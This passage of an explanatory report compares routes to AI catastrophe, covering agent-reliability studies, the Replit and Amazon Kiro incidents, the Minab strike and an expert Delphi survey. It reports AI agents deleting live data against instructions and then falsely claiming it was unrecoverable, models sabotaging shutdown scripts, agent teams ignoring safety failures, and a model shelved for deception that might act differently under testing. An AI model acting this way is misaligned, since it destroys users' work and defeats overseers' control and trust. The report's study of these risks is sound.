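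### Tests on newer models

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the results on model size. When each answer is a single letter, the incoherence score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common one, divided by the number of wrong answers. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores 0.125.

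A better model can look less coherent when incoherence is measured as the share of wrong answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the question. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. On 50 of them it gives the same wrong answer every time, and it gets the other 50 right eight times in ten. Of its 600 wrong answers, 100 differ from its usual answer, so its incoherence is about 17%. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time on only 5 questions, always gets 45 right, and gets the other 50 right nine times in ten. Of its 100 wrong answers, 50 differ from its usual answer, so its incoherence is 50%. The larger model's incoherence score is three times as high, even though it departs from its usual answer half as often.

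Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three model families. But the flaw does not obviously explain the link with long reasoning, because models are wrong more often on the questions they reason about longest, and repeated wrong answers lower the score.

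They also asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models 175 short, clear questions, each 20 times. All 20 answers were compatible with one another for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The newest model, Claude Fable 5, is much more recent than any in the original study. But short questions are a poor test of how models behave on long tasks, and Graham and colleagues caution that a good result does not prove that a model is coherent.

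To study misalignment, researchers have trained models on a narrow bad habit, and these models contradicted themselves far more. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible identities when Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was. Asked about its goals, it wrote in one answer that it sought maximum power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. Models like this may be poor stand-ins for an AI system that steadily pursues a wrong goal.

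Studies of longer tasks further support the "Hot Mess" paper. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of nearly 200 tasks, such as web research and customer service. The newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Results still varied a good deal between runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be partly because a model that fails a task all five times counts as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a reliable agent can still pursue goals that its user does not want.

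Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks, the longest of which would take a person two hours or more. They looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent's use of its tools suddenly becomes disorganised. The strongest models had meltdowns most often, in up to 19% of runs, and the researchers attribute this to the models' more ambitious plans. The variability of results also increased much more from short tasks to long ones for the strongest models than for mid-level ones. The researchers ran every task several times, but they calculated this increase from differences between tasks, not between repeated attempts at the same task, so it doesn't directly replicate the "Hot Mess" result.

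An agent can also break its own rules within a single run. In the simulated businesses of *YC-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 made the most money of four closely studied models, but it once accepted work from a client it had blacklisted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored rules it had written down and went bankrupt in two of three runs.

Other errors are very consistent. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined false factual answers that models gave with high confidence. In models that had completed the final stage of training, which makes them follow instructions, 68% of these errors repeated the same invented name or fact when the question was asked again. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow coloured paths through a picture and report eight colours in order. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, though a great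 many wrong sequences were possible.

Task type therefore seems to matter more than model size. Failures on long tasks often differ from one attempt to the next, while mistakes about facts or pictures often recur. No study appears to have repeated the full "Hot Mess" experiment on the models in use in late 2026.

### Teams of AI agents

Companies increasingly divide long tasks among several agents, which can lead to failures that no single agent would have caused alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and none had a hostile role.

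In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody unnecessarily, the average cost would have been $1,445 per patient (27 × $4,000 plus 73 × $500, divided by 100). The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the safety requirement and meeting the cost limit.

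Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two weakest models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave on another.

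Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it was missing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or pass it on. Developers usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here that left nobody in charge of the whole program.

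Having the programmers review one another's work, or having the manager review it, did not reliably help, with or without instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety nor requiring them to report concerns to the manager closed the gap.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. In the news task, teams came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. NASA's safety staff had lacked the kind of authority given to the safety lead before both shuttle accidents.

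Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. That calculation relies on correlations and on another AI model's reading of the transcripts. Adding a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points, and adding a lead with a specification raised it by 32. These gains are stronger evidence because the researchers introduced the lead themselves and measured the result.

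Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap in the news task. The study also covered only Claude models, and its tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost. Within those limits, it describes something close to an organisational accident, in which no agent was working towards a harmful goal.

### The Replit deletion and the Amazon outages

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the live database and then wrote, falsely, that the data could not be restored. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually, and posts that LatestLY reproduced confirm that the restore function worked. The OECD's incident entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes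 the loss as permanent, which conflicts with Lemkin's account. It also reports that the agent invented data to cover up its error.

Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model can write a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. One run also cannot show whether the failure was erratic or consistent, that is, whether the agent would delete the database again under the same conditions.

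Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its restore function and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Errors involving Amazon's own AI tools caused at least two outages at its cloud computing business, according to the Financial Times, as summarised by The Standard. Blame for the outages was disputed. The longer outage, in December 2025, lasted 13 hours and interrupted a system that customers used. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

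Amazon replied that the disruption affected a single service in one region and came from a user's mistake in setting access controls, GeekWire reported. It said the second incident did not affect any service for customers. It also called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying a person or any other tool could have made the same error. Gizmodo objected that an AI agent, not a person, had made it.

Both accounts can be true, because the agent chose a drastic action and the access controls failed to contain it. According to the Financial Times text quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and in these two cases nobody else had to approve the changes. Kiro normally asks for authorisation, but the engineer in the December incident had wider permissions than expected. The incident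 was an accident under either account, and a much smaller one than Microsoft's email outage in November 2026.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The deadliest disputed case occurred in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

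Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A failure of this kind could happen even if all the software worked correctly. If a database still listed a building as a military site, a program could pass that entry on, and an officer short of time could approve the strike. To establish over-reliance on AI, investigators would need to know what the system displayed, how long anyone had to check it, and whether officers with the same outdated intelligence but no AI would have struck the same building.

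The strike was deliberate, but if the people who ordered it did not know that the building was a school, they did not intend to kill children. As with the Patriot battery at Dhahran, people may disagree about whether to count the strike as an accident.

### Whether misalignment counts as an accident

Harm from misalignment is an accident in the sense that no person wanted it. That matters for assigning blame, but it is a poor guide to prevention. Forecasts may also differ greatly depending on whether they count misalignment as an accident or list it separately.

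Many defences against accidents assume that faults are unrelated to the safeguards, as when a disk fails and its backup is unaffected. An AI agent whose goal is to free storage space might delete a hospital's backup because it takes up a lot of room, without intending any harm. Repeating the task would not help if the agent made the same choice each time, and a second model might miss the mistake too, since models tend to share mistakes. Limits outside the agent's control, such as the hospital's holding area for deleted records, still work if the agent cannot get around them.

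People can also easily see a purpose in a model's behaviour where there is none. Graham and colleagues describe experiments in which models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, apparently to protect themselves. Other researchers later found that most of this resistance disappeared when the instructions stated clearly that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. An ambiguous instruction had produced behaviour that looked like a survival instinct. In real use, the sabotage would have been just as harmful whatever its cause, but a clearer instruction would have prevented most of it.

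Tests are more likely to reveal consistent misbehaviour than random failures. A random failure that happens once in 100,000 runs will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 runs, whereas a model that regularly deceives its users should be caught quickly. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

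The tests found the behaviour in this case, and OpenAI accepted a delay because of them. But they cannot show how often such behaviour goes undetected, particularly if a model, unlike a random fault, can detect tests and behave differently during them.

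## Expert judgement on accidents, attacks and other routes to AI catastrophe

No past disaster shows how an AI system might kill a million people, so forecasts of such an event depend largely on judgement. In late 2025 researchers asked a large panel of AI risk specialists to estimate the danger from attacks, misalignment, unreliable systems and many other sources.

### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

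The panel considered 24 risks, which earlier research had condensed from 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts gave one set of estimates assuming that organisations and governments take no further precautions specific to AI, and another assuming that they take cost-effective ones.

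| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With cost-effective precautions | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |

The first row, "Dangerous capabilities", covers what a model can do, such as deceive people, design weapons or copy itself. It supports neither side of the argument, because the harm could come from malicious people, a misaligned system or a plain failure. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both of the first two rows.

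It is fairer to compare weapons and cyberattacks with misalignment and with "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail when conditions change. With precautions, the panel put weapons and cyberattacks at 12% and misalignment at 9%. It put lack of capability or robustness between 5% and 10%, since every risk was at least 5% and only five others exceeded 10%. The panel therefore thought deliberate harm somewhat more likely to be catastrophic than either kind of unintended harm.

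That ranking is uncertain. Without new precautions, the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The two risks also had different groups of raters, because experts judged only the risks they knew. And the list splits unintended harm across several rows, including false information that AI systems spread inadvertently and failures among interacting agents.

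Adding the rows together would not solve this, because it would count many scenarios twice. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results that way.

On one question, the whole panel did choose from the same list, picking the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and concentration of power came second, with 23.5%. However, people may worry about a risk for reasons other than its likelihood. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth by expected severity.

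### How far to trust the estimates

The study's definition of catastrophe is much broader than the usual one. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate a risk by its worst type of harm, so a loss of $100 billion counts even if nobody dies. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths, far short of a million. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for financial loss from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already do more damage than that each year. Much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore reflect expensive computer crime, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

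The same category includes autonomous weapons that armies use in war. One panellist thought AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in Ukraine. The survey gives no separate figure for attacks by terrorists or hackers, which are what most people have in mind when they compare accidents with attacks.

Saeri and colleagues recruited the panel through invitations, self-nomination and professional networks, so it was not a random sample of experts. Of the 826 invitations they could trace, 163 received a response. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and perhaps most worried about the risk they chose to study. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

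Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but "catastrophe" there means an event that kills about 800 million people, so the figures are not directly comparable.

An average can also hide disagreement within a panel. If three-quarters of the experts give 6% and the rest give 66%, the average is 21%, a figure that none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record.

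It is also unclear how much of the danger AI adds. When Slattery (2026) announced the results in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the estimates would change if they covered all sources of each risk, not only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would barely change, experts may simply be associating AI with dangers that already existed. A war or financial crisis in 2029 will almost certainly involve AI in some way, whether or not AI made it worse.

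These limits affect the percentages more than the reasons behind them. The survey is useful evidence that specialists take both deliberate and unintended harm seriously, but weak evidence about which is more likely.

### The case for putting attacks first

An attacker chooses the target, timing and method that will do the most damage, and can try again after a failure. An accident has no one directing it, so it usually does less damage than the same equipment could do at worst, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

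AI may also increase the number of people able to carry out such an attack. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that one motivated person with AI could accomplish what once took a team of experts and considerable resources. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to kill on a huge scale and that one in 1,000 of them has the skill to do it, which makes one dangerous person. If AI raises that share to one in 50, there are 20 dangerous people, even though the number who want to kill hasn't changed.

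Biological weapons are the usual example, because a pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released. Grey and Segerie point to the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people, and the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. The lower figure for 1918 is more than 100,000 times the death toll of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If an engineered pathogen could spread as widely, one successful attack would kill more people than any software accident on record.

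Those pandemics were natural, however, and no biological attack has killed nearly as many people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but killed nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Its nerve gas attack on the city's subway two years later killed more than a dozen people. People who worry most about attacks can argue that the cult lacked the kind of knowledge AI might supply. Sceptics can reply that growing and spreading a pathogen takes practical skill, which a model's advice may not replace.

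### The case for putting accidents first

Very few people want to kill a million others, but everyone who builds or runs AI systems makes mistakes. If 10,000 organisations let AI agents control something dangerous, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of a disastrous error, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% a year. With 100,000 such organisations it is nearly 10%, even if each is as careful as before. If they all use the same model, one flaw could affect many of them together, so there would be fewer separate disasters, but each could be larger.

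One Delphi panellist began with an anecdote about a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database, and imagined the same mistake with an aviation authority's passenger records. The panellist then imagined an agent that controls laboratory experiments and creates a deadly virus while trying to solve a medical problem. Such an accident could spread as far as a biological attack. A partial precedent is the anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. It killed at least 66 people, more than Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological attacks combined.

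The weakness of this argument is that nearly all mistakes stay small, because somebody notices, stops the system and repairs the damage. For an accident to kill a million people, the harm would have to continue past the point at which people would normally intervene. This could happen with a virus that spreads, a failure that moves too fast through connected systems, or a capable AI system that resists correction. The last possibility accounts for much of the concern about misalignment.

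The panel disagreed about how likely this is. One expert expected that by 2030 models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought a misaligned model with that ability could mount sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems with slightly wrong goals to do real but limited economic and social damage. A third doubted that AI tools could yet form their own goals. All three wrote in 2025, and models have advanced considerably since then.

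The case for putting accidents first is much stronger if misalignment counts as an accident than if only erratic failures and human slips do, because a misaligned system, like an attacker, may get around safeguards.

### Structural causes

A third group of researchers thinks both camps leave out the most important causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that "accident" and "misuse" describe only the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. They proposed a "structural" perspective, which examines how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

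Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent but debated interpretation, Europe's railways contributed because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden submarines and missiles easier to find, a government could feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would then raise the risk of war without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting.

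Incentives can also help cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

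The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published later in 2019, supported the technical explanation, finding that the software had never correctly identified the victim as a pedestrian. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Either better software or less pressure on the engineers might have saved her.

By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's rough test, a cause is structural if the danger would stay about the same even if any one person or organisation behaved better. In a race to build autonomous weapons, for example, a country that holds back may only fall behind. They recommend shared rules and institutions for such cases and cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can sometimes agree on them. Structural causes are a useful addition to the study of accidents and attacks, but their contribution is hard to quantify because pressure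 of some kind precedes almost every disaster as well as many projects that end safely.

### Krueger's objection and the replies

The AI researcher David Krueger went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that most of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is structural, like climate change. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Krueger wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. In his view, calling the result an accident understates their responsibility, because they should have known better, while calling it misuse wrongly suggests that someone wanted the outcome.

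Several readers of Krueger's post disputed what "accident" implies. John Wentworth associated the word with "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can suggest that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but worried that people would make the opposite mistake of concluding that developers simply need to take more care, overlooking the incentives against it. Erich Grunewald added that aviation uses "accident" for any unplanned and undesired loss, which is roughly Leveson's definition.

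The critics are right about engineering usage, in which an accident can be somebody's fault. Krueger later clarified that the objection was less to the words themselves than to sorting every risk into one of two categories, which is a harder objection to answer. Steven Byrnes, who had defended the word "accident", agreed that the two categories do not cover everything. In Byrnes's example, two countries at war each tell an AI system to help them win, and the systems follow their instructions and together kill everyone. No system malfunctioned, and the countries need not have been "bad actors".

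Byrnes still wanted to distinguish an AI system that does what its designers intended from one that does something they never wanted. Krueger replied that even this distinction is less clear than it seems, since neither country intended to wipe out humanity. Rob Bensinger would class it as an accident if a would-be dictator built a powerful AI system and lost control of it, because the dictator's wishes would no longer affect what happened. The same event can therefore fall into different categories depending on whether events are counted by motive or by mechanism.

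### Where other classifications put misalignment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, sorts AI risks into three groups. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control over AI systems. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. The malfunctions group therefore covers misalignment as well as ordinary errors, which makes it close to a safety engineer's definition of an accident.

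Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere:

| Classification | Deliberate harm | Misalignment | Ordinary errors | Races and wider social effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | AI systems that escape control | Organisational risks | AI races |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Misalignment | An amplifier of other risks | Systemic risks, with races as an amplifier |
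| Saeri and colleagues | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Mainly the same group as misalignment | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |

Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes the other risks more likely and more severe, not as a main cause. Misalignment is one of their three main causes, so this classification does not imply that they expect little unintended harm.

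### Evidence that would move each side

Once people agree on definitions, the case for attacks as a route to catastrophe depends mainly on how much AI helps someone who already wants to kill on a large scale. Controlled trials can measure part of this by giving untrained people realistic laboratory tasks and letting only some of them use a current model. The case would be stronger if those with the model did much better. It would be weaker if their advantage stayed small through several generations of models, although a trained biologist might benefit in ways a novice does not. Evidence from foiled plots would help show whether would-be attackers fail for lack of knowledge, materials or practical skill.

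The main uncertainty about accidents is whether mistakes can grow large enough to cause a catastrophe. Researchers could track whether the worst AI failures get bigger and take longer to repair as more organisations rely on the same few models. A fault that disabled hospitals in several countries and continued despite every attempt to switch it off would be strong evidence that they can, even if people contained it before anyone died. If failures stayed local and people kept repairing them quickly while use of AI expanded, that would count against the forecast.

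Evidence on misalignment could change the comparison more than either of these. Developers would need to find out whether models that deceive their testers also deceive people in ordinary use, whether the deception continues after attempts to train it away, and whether limits outside the model still work against it. Repeated failures of those limits would raise the estimate for unintended catastrophe and give developers reason to borrow more defences from security engineering.

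Whether the structural view holds depends on how competitors respond when one company is careful. If a developer delays a dangerous model and its rivals also delay, or at least do not hurry, better practice at individual companies can reduce the total risk. If rivals use the delay to get ahead, only shared rules are likely to help. The Delphi panel was fairly hopeful. It thought cost-effective precautions would cut the danger from competitive dynamics from about 17% to 7%, one of the two largest falls for any risk. One panellist suggested that AI developers could set up a mutual insurance company, which would make each developer pay for the others' disasters and so give them a reason to police one another. The panellist was less certain that anything similar would work between countries.
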